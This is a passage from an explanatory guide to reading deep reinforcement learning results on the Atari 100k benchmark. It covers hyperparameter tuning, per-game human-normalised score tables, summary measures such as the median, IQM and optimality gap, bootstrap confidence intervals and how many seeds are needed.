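THC scores were highest across games, partly because of how the score is calculated. It depends on each value's best and worst rank, so adding situations can raise it but never lower it. In the example above, adding a third game in which the medium rate ranked first, the low rate second and the high rate third would raise the score from 2/3 to 5/6. A score over 26 games will therefore tend to be higher than a score over two agents or two budgets, even if settings are no less consistent across games.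 Comparing the scores for agents and budgets is fairer, because each covers two situations. The reversals in individual games are better evidence of the effect of games than the THC score is. Most of the published examples come from the 10-million-step runs, so they don't show how large the differences are at 100,000 steps.

### Rankings that change with the budget

The amount of training can also change which algorithm looks best. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared seven agents from the DQN family on Atari 100k and in runs of 200 million frames. C51, QRDQN and IQN learn which rewards an action might lead to and how likely each is, while the others learn only the average. One of those others, the 2016 dueling agent, estimates separately how good a situation is and how much better each action is than the alternatives.

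The three agents that learn a whole distribution overtake the dueling agent in long runs. At 100,000 steps the dueling agent has the highest median of all seven:

| Agent | Median HNS | Mean HNS | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The dueling agent's median is more than twice C51's, but C51 has the higher mean, so the reversal depends partly on the summary score. Korkmaz attributes the pattern to how much data each agent needs, since learning a whole distribution takes more experience than learning an average. A theorem in the paper shows that a simpler, less accurate learner can do better with little data and worse with a lot. The proof applies to a specially constructed class of problems with linear models, so it shows that such reversals are possible,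 but not that they must happen on Atari.

Korkmaz argues that researchers studying small-budget learning chose the wrong baselines because they assumed that the best agent at 200 million frames would also be the best at 100,000 steps. The main example is DrQ, whose designers reported a gain of 82% over DER but did not compare DrQ with the dueling agent they had built it on. Korkmaz ran that comparison and found a gain of only 11%. When other researchers reran DrQ with more seeds, its score fell below the dueling agent's.

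This comparison also has a tuning problem. Korkmaz gave the baselines exactly the settings from the DrQ paper to keep the comparison fair. But DrQ's designers chose those settings for an agent with a dueling network, so they may suit the dueling agent better than C51, QRDQN or IQN. The comparison between DrQ and the dueling agent is safer, because any advantage from the settings should favour DrQ. This makes the drop from 82% to 11% the more reliable finding.

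### How much tuning matters compared with seeds

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that tuning is often a larger source of uncertainty than random seeds. They studied offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed recording of play without acting in the environment during training. They trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half of them from Atari games, and tried about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset.

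Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of these pairs, and in 83% with outlying configurations excluded. Among the best quarter of configurations, scores varied about as much between seeds as between configurations. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of how well one configuration performs, but it can't show whether a baseline would do better with a different configuration. On 49 datasets of simulated robot control, tuning reversed the ranking of two well-known algorithms, IQL and BCQ.

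The same study also suggests that settings can be made to transfer better than the Atari results above imply. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of configurations in each training environment and used the median value of each hyperparameter as a new default. They then tested these defaults on 25 environments not used to choose them. The IQM, measured against the agents that had produced the recordings, rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70 with the new ones. Full tuning on each environment reached 0.93, so about half the benefit of tuning carried over to new environments.

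These figures may differ for Atari 100k, where an agent's settings also affect the gameplay it learns from. Some tasks are more sensitive to settings than others. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that scores on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changed sharply with the settings, while scores on the simpler task of balancing a pendulum hardly changed. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds of task, tuning will raise scores most on the sensitive ones, and a few of these can lift the average.

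### What to look for in a paper

A paper should give the tuning budget for the new method and for each baseline: the number of configurations tried, the seeds and steps per configuration, and the rule for picking the winner. Omi and colleagues found 25 to 50 configurations to be a practical compromise. The number of configurations alone isn't enough, though, as the SimPLe paper's 96 combinations for Rainbow show. Kielak also complained that the paper had omitted the resulting settings, which now appear in the revised version's appendix.

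If the tuning budgets are unequal, it helps to work out which method the difference favours. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) presents a new network design for an existing agent, PQN, and keeps PQN's original hyperparameters. Those settings were chosen without the new design, so they are more likely to favour the baseline, which makes a gain more convincing. Scores copied from an earlier paper deserve more suspicion, because that paper may have used another version of the environment or another way of choosing which scores to report.

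The next thing to find is the list of games used during development. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the 20 games used for most of its analysis and reports its main results on 60. With that list, a reader can see that 17 of the 20 are also among the 26 games in Atari 100k, so only nine of those 26 could count as held out. The other 40 games in the full suite are a better test.

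Settings that differ between benchmarks are another sign of tuning. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* sets ITC's two added hyperparameters, a distance cost and a wildcard cost, to 0.05 and 0.01 for Atari 100k but to 0.6 and 0.3 for Craftax-classic, a survival game. The values for MinAtar, a third benchmark, fall in between. Anyone who applies ITC to a new environment will have to search for values again, and the Atari score does not account for that search. These differences don't show that ITC has overfitted Atari.

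The last thing to check is whether the method uses the same settings in every game. The usual rule on the 57-game Atari suite, which *Hadamax Encoding* states, forbids tuning for individual games. The Gopher results show how much breaking this rule could raise a paper's scores. On Atari 100k, per-game tuning also undermines the claim to sample efficiency. A designer who tries 20 settings in a game, at 100,000 steps each, has used two million steps to produce a score reported as the result of 100,000.

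## Read the score game by game

Most Atari 100k papers include a table of each agent's raw score in each of the 26 games. Readers can use it to see which games produced the published summary score and to check that the score is correct. In the appendix of the BBF paper, for example, Schwarzer and colleagues list raw scores for seven agents, along with the random and human reference scores. EfficientZero's scores are averages over only 3 seeds per game, compared with 50 for BBF.

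### Convert the raw scores and check the mean

The first step is to convert every raw score to HNS. The raw scores in the table below come from the BBF paper, and the other columns are new calculations from that paper's figures. The margin is the human score minus the random score. A game's share is its HNS divided by the sum of the HNS for all 26 games. The last column gives the HNS of SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on.

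| Game | Margin | BBF raw score | BBF HNS | Share of BBF's total | SR-SPR HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.8 | 370.6 | 12.81 | 21.9% | 0.83 |
| Demon Attack | 1,818.9 | 13,341.4 | 7.25 | 12.4% | 1.46 |
| Boxing | 12.0 | 85.8 | 7.14 | 12.2% | 3.81 |
| Krull | 1,067.5 | 8,223.4 | 6.21 | 10.6% | 4.04 |
| Road Runner | 7,833.5 | 33,426.8 | 4.27 | 7.3% | 1.72 |
| James Bond | 273.8 | 1,129.6 | 4.02 | 6.9% | 1.32 |
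| Assault | 519.6 | 2,098.5 | 3.61 | 6.2% | 1.67 |
| Kangaroo | 2,983.0 | 6,614.7 | 2.20 | 3.8% | 1.20 |
| Crazy Climber | 25,048.9 | 58,431.8 | 1.90 | 3.3% | 1.39 |
| Pong | 35.3 | 16.7 | 1.06 | 1.8% | 0.67 |
| Up N Down | 11,159.8 | 12,101.7 | 1.04 | 1.8% | 10.03 |
| Chopper Command | 6,576.8 | 7,549.3 | 1.02 | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| Bank Heist | 738.9 | 732.9 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 0.70 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 25.5 | 0.86 | 1.5% | 0.86 |
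| Kung Fu Master | 22,477.8 | 18,991.7 | 0.83 | 1.4% | 0.82 |
| Battle Zone | 34,827.5 | 24,459.8 | 0.63 | 1.1% | 0.44 |
| Frostbite | 4,269.5 | 2,384.8 | 0.54 | 0.9% | 0.59 |
| Gopher | 2,154.9 | 1,331.2 | 0.50 | 0.9% | 0.21 |
| Asterix | 8,293.3 | 3,946.1 | 0.45 | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| Q*bert | 13,291.1 | 4,447.1 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 0.29 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,644.3 | 2,008.3 | 0.26 | 0.4% | 0.19 |
| Hero | 29,799.4 | 7,818.6 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 0.25 |
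| Amidar | 1,713.7 | 244.6 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.12 |
| Alien | 6,899.9 | 1,173.2 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| Seaquest | 41,986.3 | 1,232.5 | 0.03 | under 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Private Eye | 69,546.4 | 40.5 | 0.00 | under 0.1% | 0.00 |

BBF's 26 values add up to 58.4, and dividing by 26 gives 2.247, the same mean that Schwarzer and colleagues published.

Published means do not always match the raw scores printed with them. *PLASTIC* (2023), a paper on keeping an agent's network able to learn, lists a mean of 0.562 for EfficientZero, but the raw scores in the same column give 1.94. It also prints the same 26 scores for its own agent in two tables, with the correct mean of 0.968 in one and 0.939 in the other. A third table puts the reference scores of four games in the wrong rows, so that Road Runner has Seaquest's. The mean published there, 0.933, matches the correct reference scores, so the mistake affects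 only the printed table. The misplaced scores would give 0.88.

### Find the games that carry the mean

Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull account for 57% of BBF's total, and the top seven games account for 78%. BBF is below human level in 14 games, which together account for only 10%. If BBF doubled its HNS in all 14, its mean would rise by 0.23, less than half of what Breakout contributes.

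The same calculation works for the gain over a baseline, which matters more for detecting task overfitting. BBF's mean is 0.975 higher than SR-SPR's. Breakout adds 0.46 to that lead, Demon Attack adds 0.22 and Boxing adds 0.13, while Up N Down, where SR-SPR is far ahead, subtracts 0.35. BBF's lead in the mean is therefore concentrated in a few games, even though it beats SR-SPR in 22 of the 26. In Chopper Command its HNS rises from 0.24 to 1.02, and in Asterix from 0.08 to 0.45. These are large improvements, but together they add only 0.04 to the mean.

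### Leave one game out

The next step is to recalculate the mean with each of the 26 games left out in turn. The table shows the removal that lowers each agent's mean the most. IRIS is an agent that learns inside a world model.

| Agent | Mean HNS | Game with the highest HNS | Share of total | Mean without that game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 2.247 | Breakout (12.81) | 22% | 1.82 |
| EfficientZero | 1.945 | Breakout (14.32) | 28% | 1.45 |
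| SR-SPR | 1.272 | Up N Down (10.03) | 30% | 0.92 |
| IRIS | 1.046 | Boxing (5.83) | 21% | 0.85 |

SR-SPR depends on one game more than the others do. Removing any game except Up N Down leaves its mean between 1.16 and 1.32.

When comparing two agents, a reader should remove the same game from both. With all 26 games, SR-SPR has a higher mean than IRIS, 1.272 to 1.046. Without Up N Down, IRIS leads 1.08 to 0.92. BBF leads SR-SPR whichever game is removed, although its lead shrinks to 0.54 without Breakout and grows to 1.37 without Up N Down.

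Removing an agent's best game always lowers its mean, so a drop alone is not a sign of overfitting. This check shows only how much a conclusion depends on one game.

### Check a suspicious score

In the BBF table, SR-SPR's raw score in Up N Down, a driving game, is 112,450.3. The other six agents scored between 3,075 and 17,264, and the human reference is 11,693. SR-SPR's score may contain an extra digit, because 11,245 would fit well among the others.

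The published mean of 1.272 is evidence against a misprint in the table, because it matches the raw scores only if SR-SPR scored 112,450. A score of 11,245 would give a mean of 0.92.

Other papers also report very high scores for agents of this kind. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, by D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues, introduced SR-SPR, a version of SPR that makes many more learning updates per step of play (a higher replay ratio) and periodically resets part or all of the network so that it can cope with them. *PLASTIC* lists SR-SPR scores in Up N Down of 91,435 at a replay ratio of 4 and 95,501 at a ratio of 8. The BBF table does not give a replay ratio for SR-SPR, but it was probably 16, the highest SR-SPR's developers used, which would fit the upward trend.

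These figures may all come from the developers' own runs, so they are stronger evidence against a misprint than against a mistake in the experiment. *PLASTIC* also provides separate evidence from DrQ, a different agent, which scored 3,691 points in Up N Down without resets and 15,464 with them. Adding the paper's other changes raised the score to 66,473. By contrast, the seven versions of plain SPR in *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) scored between 7,953 and 10,859. A score of 112,450 is also possible in the game, since *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists two agents with far larger training budgets that scored 966,590 and 999,999.

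The score is therefore almost certainly real, and resets probably contributed a lot to it. But the advantage does not reliably persist when the method changes. BBF uses a stronger version of SR-SPR's resets, yet it scored only 12,102. The PLASTIC agent's score fell from 66,473 to 33,203 as its replay ratio rose from 2 to 8, whereas SR-SPR's score rose with the ratio. A 10.03 in one game is weak evidence that SR-SPR learns faster in general, and the IQM limits the influence of such a score.

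### Count the games above human level and near zero

BBF beats the human reference in 12 of the 26 games. Three of those wins are narrow: Chopper Command at 1.02, Up N Down at 1.04 and Pong at 1.06. Bank Heist falls slightly short at 0.97. Small changes in these four games could move the count from 12 to as low as 9 or as high as 13, so a difference of one or two games between agents means little.

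Published counts of games with above-human scores also need checking. The SPR paper, *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), claims above-human scores in seven games but names only six. The BBF table also has SPR above the human reference score in six games, though it averages SPR's scores over 100 seeds and the original paper used 10.

At the other end, BBF's HNS is 0.0002 in Private Eye and 0.03 in Seaquest. All seven agents are near zero in both games. In Private Eye, none of them scored more than 100 points, and one, DrQ(ε), did worse than random play. We can't tell from scores this low which agent learns better. Even ten times BBF's HNS in Seaquest would be only about 0.3. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that no agent reaches human level in all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

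### How the margin changes a game's weight

An extra point raises an agent's HNS more when the margin between the human reference and random play is smaller. In Boxing the margin is only 12 points, so each extra point raises HNS by 0.083. In Private Eye it is about 69,500, so an agent needs almost 5,800 more points for the same increase. These weights depend on how each game awards points and how well one person played it, and nobody set them deliberately.

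A game's highest possible HNS also depends on both its margin and its maximum score. An agent cannot get more than 21 in Pong, so even perfect play gives an HNS of only 1.18, whereas Breakout allows scores more than twelve times the margin. As a result, excelling at Pong barely affects a method's mean HNS, but excelling at Breakout can put it at the top of the benchmark.

The margin between random and human scores is even smaller in Double Dunk, a basketball game in the full Atari suite. Aitchison and colleagues list −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human. An agent that merely drew every match would have an HNS of 8.6.

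Changing the lower or upper reference score doesn't remove the problem. Bellemare and colleagues first considered dividing by the random score alone. Random play scores almost nothing in Freeway, so agents that scored 10 to 20 points there got normalised scores in the thousands, while no learning agent got above 1 in Asteroids. They then tried the range of scores from 37 simple baseline agents, including some that held a single action throughout. This made most games comparable, but each game's weight still depended on which baselines they included. They also considered adding human scores, but warned that these bring their own problems.

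### Where the human scores come from

For the scores published with DQN in 2015, the professional tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off and no pausing. After about two hours of practice, the tester played each game for around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each.

The scores now in use differ from the 2015 scores. In Seaquest the score was 20,182 in 2015 and is 42,054.7 now, and in Boxing it was 4.3 and is now 12.1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* credits the current scores to the DQN work and notes that DeepMind's DQN Zoo, a collection of agents, distributes the same values. The SPR paper credits them to Ziyu Wang and colleagues, who introduced the dueling agent in 2016. The differences from the 2015 scores support the second attribution, so the published test conditions may not describe the scores that researchers use today.

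The choice between the two sets greatly affects some results. Using 4.3 as the human score in Boxing would raise BBF's HNS in that game to 20.4 and its mean over the 26 games from 2.25 to 2.76.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the human tester's score is too low a reference to support claims of superhuman play. They called it a beginner's score and compared it with human world records, which they found for 58 games. The median world record has an HNS of 44. Rainbow's median HNS after 200 million frames was about 2, twice the tester's level, but its median fell to 4.2% when they replaced the tester's scores with the world records.

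They also objected to time limits. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. People set their records over several hours. Human scores from short sessions are not comparable with agent scores from long ones, so it helps to check the time limit before trusting a very high HNS.

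The choice of human reference can change which agent ranks first. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, compared MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, with GDI-H³, which Fan helped to develop. MuZero had the higher median against the usual human scores, but GDI-H³ had the higher median against world records.

World records are a poor replacement for the testers' scores on Atari 100k, however, because a tester with two hours of practice is a closer match for the agents than someone who has played a game for years. The objections to the testers' scores apply mainly to claims of "superhuman" play, which need a stronger human comparison.

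### How the per-game table can mislead

A high score in a game that dominates the mean may reflect a real skill. After 600 games of Breakout, DeepMind's agent learned to dig a tunnel around the side of the wall so that the ball bounced among the bricks from behind, according to Discover Magazine's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games*. This strategy scores far more than only returning the ball, and a careful designer would want an agent to learn it. EfficientZero and BBF work very differently, yet both scored over 370 in Breakout and about 13,000 in Demon Attack, so it is less likely that some peculiarity of BBF produced its scores in those games. These similar scores are still weak evidence against task overfitting, because the developers of both agents evaluated them on the same 26 games.

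Readers can also find patterns that aren't there. BBF almost matches the human reference on Bank Heist, a maze game, so the three maze games near the bottom of its table (Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man) don't show that it is bad at mazes in general. There are 14,950 ways to pick four games out of 26, and some of those groups will share a feature and a low score by chance. Comparing two agents game by game has a similar problem. If the agents were equally good and each game independently had a 5% chance of showing a false difference, there would be a 74% chance of at least one false difference among the 26.

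A pattern found in the table is therefore a hypothesis to test on other games. Tutankham and Wizard of Wor would be suitable for testing a hypothesis about mazes, since both are in the full suite but not in Atari 100k. The researcher should write down the prediction before running the agent, including how low a score would have to be to support it.

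## Check what the summary score hides and how much is noise

It is hard to rank two agents from a table with 26 rows, so papers condense it into a summary score. Every summary leaves something out, and with only a few seeds per game, it also varies by chance. Before asking whether a gain comes from better learning or task overfitting, a reviewer should check that it doesn't depend on the choice of summary or on lucky seeds.

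### Six ways to summarise the same runs

Researchers used to compare agents on Atari 100k mainly by their median scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended four other measures and released a software library, rliable, that calculates them. The example below illustrates these measures with an imaginary agent that has played four games with two seeds each. All scores are HNS.

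| Game | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The mean is 1.9, and game D supplies most of it.

The median is the middle value of the game averages, or the average of the middle two when the number of games is even. Here it is (0.5 + 1.0) / 2, or 0.75. The other games affect it only by which side of the middle they fall on. If game A's average rose to 0.4 and game D's fell to 1.5, the median would still be 0.75. On Atari 100k, the median depends on the games ranked 13th and 14th, so an agent could score zero in the 12 games below them without changing it.

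The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean score of the middle 50% of runs, pooled over all games and seeds. The eight scores in order are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 5.0 and 7.0. Dropping the two lowest and two highest leaves 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, so the IQM is 0.775. It would stay the same if the two lowest scores both rose to 0.2, or if the two highest were 50 and 70.

The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of an HNS of 1, so a lower gap is better. The shortfalls here are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and three zeros, so the gap is 3.0 / 8, or 0.375. Scores above 1 count as 1, so the gap would not change if both runs in game D fell to 1.0. Papers differ in how they treat runs that score worse than random play. The formula in Omi and colleagues gives an HNS of −0.1 a shortfall of 1.1, while other papers cap the shortfall at 1.

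A performance profile is a curve that gives, for every possible score, the fraction of runs above that score. In the example, 5/8 of the runs are above 0.5, 3/8 are above 1 and 2/8 are above 4. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent is better at every level of performance, but curves often cross. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found that after long training runs, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above any threshold of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower thresholds. The curve also doesn't show which games produced which scores, so an agent that did superbly in game A and badly in game D could have the same profile as the agent in the table.

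The probability of improvement estimates how likely agent X is to beat agent Y in a game picked at random. For each game, researchers compare every run of X with every run of Y and calculate the share of pairs that X wins, counting ties as half. They then average the shares over all games. Suppose X scored 0.1 and 0.9 in game B, and Y scored 0.3 and 0.5. X's 0.9 beats both of Y's scores and its 0.1 loses to both, so X's share is 50%. The size of a win does not count, so if X won every pair in games A, B and C by 0.01 and lost every pair in game D by 5, its probability of improvement would be 75%.

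This measure can make a claimed advance look much less certain. On Procgen, Agarwal and colleagues found only a 40–50% chance that the algorithm UCB-DrAC improves on the earlier PLR, although UCB-DrAC's designers had claimed that it did. Several other published improvements were only 50–70% likely.

### How the choice of summary reverses a ranking

The appendix of the BBF paper by Schwarzer and colleagues has enough data to compare BBF with EfficientZero in six ways. The last row is a new count from the raw scores.

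| Measure | BBF | EfficientZero | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HNS | 2.247 | 1.945 | BBF |
| Median HNS | 0.917 | 1.116 | EfficientZero |
| IQM | 1.045 | 1.020 | BBF |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.344 | 0.371 | BBF |
| Games above human level | 12 | 14 | EfficientZero |
| Games with the higher score | 16 | 10 | BBF |

EfficientZero beats BBF on the median and is above human level in more games, but BBF leads on the other four measures. A truthful report could therefore favor either agent, depending on which measures it included.

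The comparison of medians depends on four scores, the 13th and 14th for each agent. BBF's are Bank Heist (0.97) and Freeway (0.86), and EfficientZero's are Q\*bert (1.07) and Pong (1.16). BBF scores slightly below the human reference in several games and EfficientZero slightly above it in several, which explains BBF's lower median and its lower count of games above the reference. EfficientZero has the higher median even though BBF beats it in Freeway and Bank Heist, because the median does not compare the agents on the same games.

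BBF's 16 wins are also weak evidence. If the agents were equally likely to win each game, one of them would win at least 16 of the 26 about a third of the time. The IQMs differ by only 0.025, and EfficientZero's was calculated from only three seeds per game. The figures don't show which agent is better overall.

A similar reversal appears in *NASDAQ*, which compares its agent with SPR using five seeds per game. The new agent has a much higher mean (0.93 against 0.65), but a lower median (0.34 against 0.42) and a slightly lower IQM (0.42 against 0.43). Its higher mean therefore comes from very high scores in a minority of games, which a reviewer should look up in the per-game table.

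### What 100 runs per game revealed

Most papers on Atari 100k had used three or five runs per game when Agarwal and colleagues examined the benchmark. To find out how reliable such results were, they trained DER, OTRainbow, DrQ, DrQ(ε), CURL and SPR 100 times on every game. With an extra 100 runs per game for DER, the study took 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool, as if each set were a separate paper, and recorded how much the summary scores varied.

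The medians varied a lot. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for DrQ(ε)'s gain over DER went from 0.01 to 0.21. For SPR's gain over DrQ, it went from −0.09 to 0.18, so five runs weren't enough to tell which agent was ahead. A reliable median needs an estimated 50 to 100 runs per game, well above the 20 or 30 that many researchers had assumed.

A median from a few runs is also biased (too high or too low on average), by an amount that depends on the agent. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the value with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's actual lead of 0.08 over DrQ(ε). With three runs, the median differed by 0.05 and the IQM by only 0.006.

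"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested how many runs it takes to detect a gain by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores were raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, detecting a 25% increase took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% increase took 100. Even when the copy's scores were unchanged, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer runs.

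Several published gains shrank or disappeared under this scrutiny:

- OTRainbow's published median was higher than DER's, but with 100 runs per game DER appeared to be the better agent.
- CURL's designers had tested their agent ten times during training and reported its best result. Scoring DER in the same way gave results far above CURL's, so most of CURL's published lead came from the scoring method.
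- SUNRISE's designers had tried eight configurations with three runs each and kept the best one separately for every game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect, then picking the best of eight sets of runs for each game. Much of SUNRISE's lead over DER could be explained by this selection of lucky runs.

The corrections to CURL and SUNRISE show why more seeds are not enough. Taking the maximum of several noisy results raises the score no matter how many seeds the experiment uses, so a reviewer should also check whether the paper reports scores from the end of training.

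A small gain may be real even if a few runs can't confirm it. In the study, SPR's gain over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it. A wide interval means that the experiment can't settle the question.

### How the stratified bootstrap builds an interval

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the score that an agent would have with unlimited runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend building one with a stratified bootstrap, which reuses the existing runs to estimate how much the result would change if someone repeated the experiment. For an agent with five seeds per game, it works like this:

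1. For each game, draw five runs at random from that game's five runs, putting each run back after drawing it. One draw might contain the second run twice and leave out the fourth.
2. Calculate the summary score, such as the IQM, from the 130 runs drawn for the 26 games.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repeats.
4. Put the resulting scores in order and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining scores is the 95% interval.

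"Stratified" means the draws happen separately within each game, so every resample contains the same 26 games in equal numbers. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score.

To test the method, they treated DER's score over 200 runs per game as the true score and counted how often intervals computed from fewer runs contained it. Ten runs per game gave good intervals for both the median and the IQM. Three runs gave intervals that were too narrow, so a 95% interval based on three runs is likely to contain the true score less than 95% of the time.

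Two agents' scores can differ reliably even when their confidence intervals overlap, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference between the scores. If that interval excludes zero, the gain is probably not due to random seeds alone.

Even a narrow interval can't rule out task overfitting, because each resample uses the same 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate how the score might change with a different set. On 55 Atari games, this gave much wider intervals than resampling only the runs. On Atari 100k, the wider interval would still give too optimistic a picture of performance on new games, since the 26 are not a random sample of Atari games and many designers have tuned on them.

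### The dispute over the IQM

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the interquartile mean (IQM) hides the games where agents fail. The IQM drops the top and bottom quarters of runs, which is meant to limit the influence of outliers. On Atari 100k, scores differ so much between games that all five runs of one game often land in the same quarter. Across the six world-model agents they compared, nearly all the runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull fell in the top quarter, and nearly all those of Private Eye and Seaquest fell in the bottom quarter. The IQM therefore tends to drop whole games, so designers have little reason to improve their agents on the hardest ones.

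Suppose every BBF run had scored exactly BBF's average for its game. The IQM would then leave out BBF's six best games, including Breakout and Boxing, and its six worst, including Alien, Amidar, Seaquest and Private Eye. It would also count only half the runs of Assault and Q\*bert. BBF's HNS could rise to 0.25 in all four of those low-scoring games without changing the IQM. In Private Eye, that would be a rise from 40 points to about 17,400.

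Lim and colleagues also object that the optimality gap ignores all progress above an HNS of 1. They add that performance profiles draw attention to high scores, because a few games stretch the scale so much that differences between low scores are hard to see. They propose a summary, Sym-HNS, that gives equal importance to two groups of games.

The case for the IQM starts from the same fact. Patterson and colleagues point out that some Atari games are almost trivial for agents and others almost impossible, and that both kinds can distort a comparison. They say the IQM was designed for this situation, so it is partly meant to drop whole games. They are much more wary of using it within one environment. Some of their DQN agents failed completely on simple tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, and the IQM would have removed those failures from the result.

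The IQM also gives narrower intervals than the alternatives. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports all three summaries for its agent, ULD, after 10 million frames per game with 10 seeds:

| Summary | Score | 95% interval | Width as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.54 | 2.34–2.75 | 16% |
| Median | 0.96 | 0.78–0.98 | 21% |
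| IQM | 0.90 | 0.88–0.94 | 7% |

One extraordinary game also can't dominate the IQM. SR-SPR's IQM would be the same if its score of 10.03 in Up N Down were 2. An agent can score zero in nearly half the games without lowering its median, but its IQM will drop sharply.

On some benchmarks, the IQM does remove unlucky seeds. *SUN* (2026), which tests a method for exploring new situations, describes a version of its agent that collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes. This version ranked second by IQM but fifth by median on one of the paper's two measures. The IQM therefore hid a weakness that would matter to a user who can train the agent only once.

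Lim and colleagues are right that the IQM can't show whether an agent has improved at the hardest games, so it should be reported with another number. It is still a reasonable test of whether an overall lead is real. Other numbers to report include the optimality gap, which includes every low score, and the mean, which includes every high one. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the mean of the lowest 25% of runs, which are the low scores the IQM drops. In the four-game example above, it is 0.05. If a method improves the IQM while this number falls, its designers have probably sacrificed performance on the hardest games to improve on others.

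### Why single games need more seeds than the summary

Scores in a single game vary far more between seeds than the summary score does. *MHWA* reports scores for each of three seeds on 14 games. The three scores were 7,800, 24,000 and 25,500 in Star Gunner, and about 3.3 million, 1.1 million and 0.7 million in Atlantis. Yet the IQM over all 14 games was 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844 for the three seeds, a standard deviation of only about 5% of the average. Lucky and unlucky runs in different games partly cancel out, and the IQM leaves out many of the most extreme scores.

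A summary also uses more data than a single game's score. With five seeds per game, an Atari 100k summary uses 130 runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals need 5 to 10 runs per game to be accurate for summaries, but at least 20 to 30 for single games. Even with 30 runs, the intervals for many games contained the true mean less often than they should.

Rare failures are one reason a few runs can mislead. Patterson and colleagues describe a small navigation task, PuddleWorld, in which about 5% of DQN runs do very badly. An experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance of containing no bad runs. If it contains none, its average will be too high and its confidence interval too narrow, because the bootstrap can only resample runs that happened. They needed about 20 runs for an accurate interval.

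Such lopsided results are common. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores passed a statistical test for a normal distribution (the bell curve). Tanaka and Mahmood also warn against reading a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect from one run. An interval around the IQM shrinks as researchers add runs, but the scores of individual runs remain just as spread out. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend showing that spread by reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

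The number of seeds also affects the risk of a chance finding among the 26 games. Suppose that two equally good agents each have three seeds per game. There are 20 equally likely ways to order the six runs by agent, and in two of them all three of one agent's runs beat all three of the other's. Luck alone therefore produces this convincing-looking result 10% of the time. Over 26 independent games, the chance of at least one such result is 94%, and the expected number is 2.6.

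| Seeds per agent | Chance of a clean sweep in one game | Chance of at least one in 26 games |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 7 | 0.06% | 1.5% |

With three seeds, a reader should expect two or three games to look like clear wins or losses even when nothing has changed. With seven, if every run of one agent beats every run of the other in a game, that is good evidence of a real difference there. Partial wins, where the runs overlap, happen by chance more often, so those games need more than seven seeds.

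A five-seed interval for one game can be wide. *NASDAQ* reports an average of 180 points for SPR in Bank Heist, with a 95% interval from 34 to 432. The BBF paper reports an average of 345.4 for SPR in the same game over 100 seeds. Differences between the two implementations may explain part of the gap, but 345.4 is well inside the five-seed interval.

### How many seeds recent papers use

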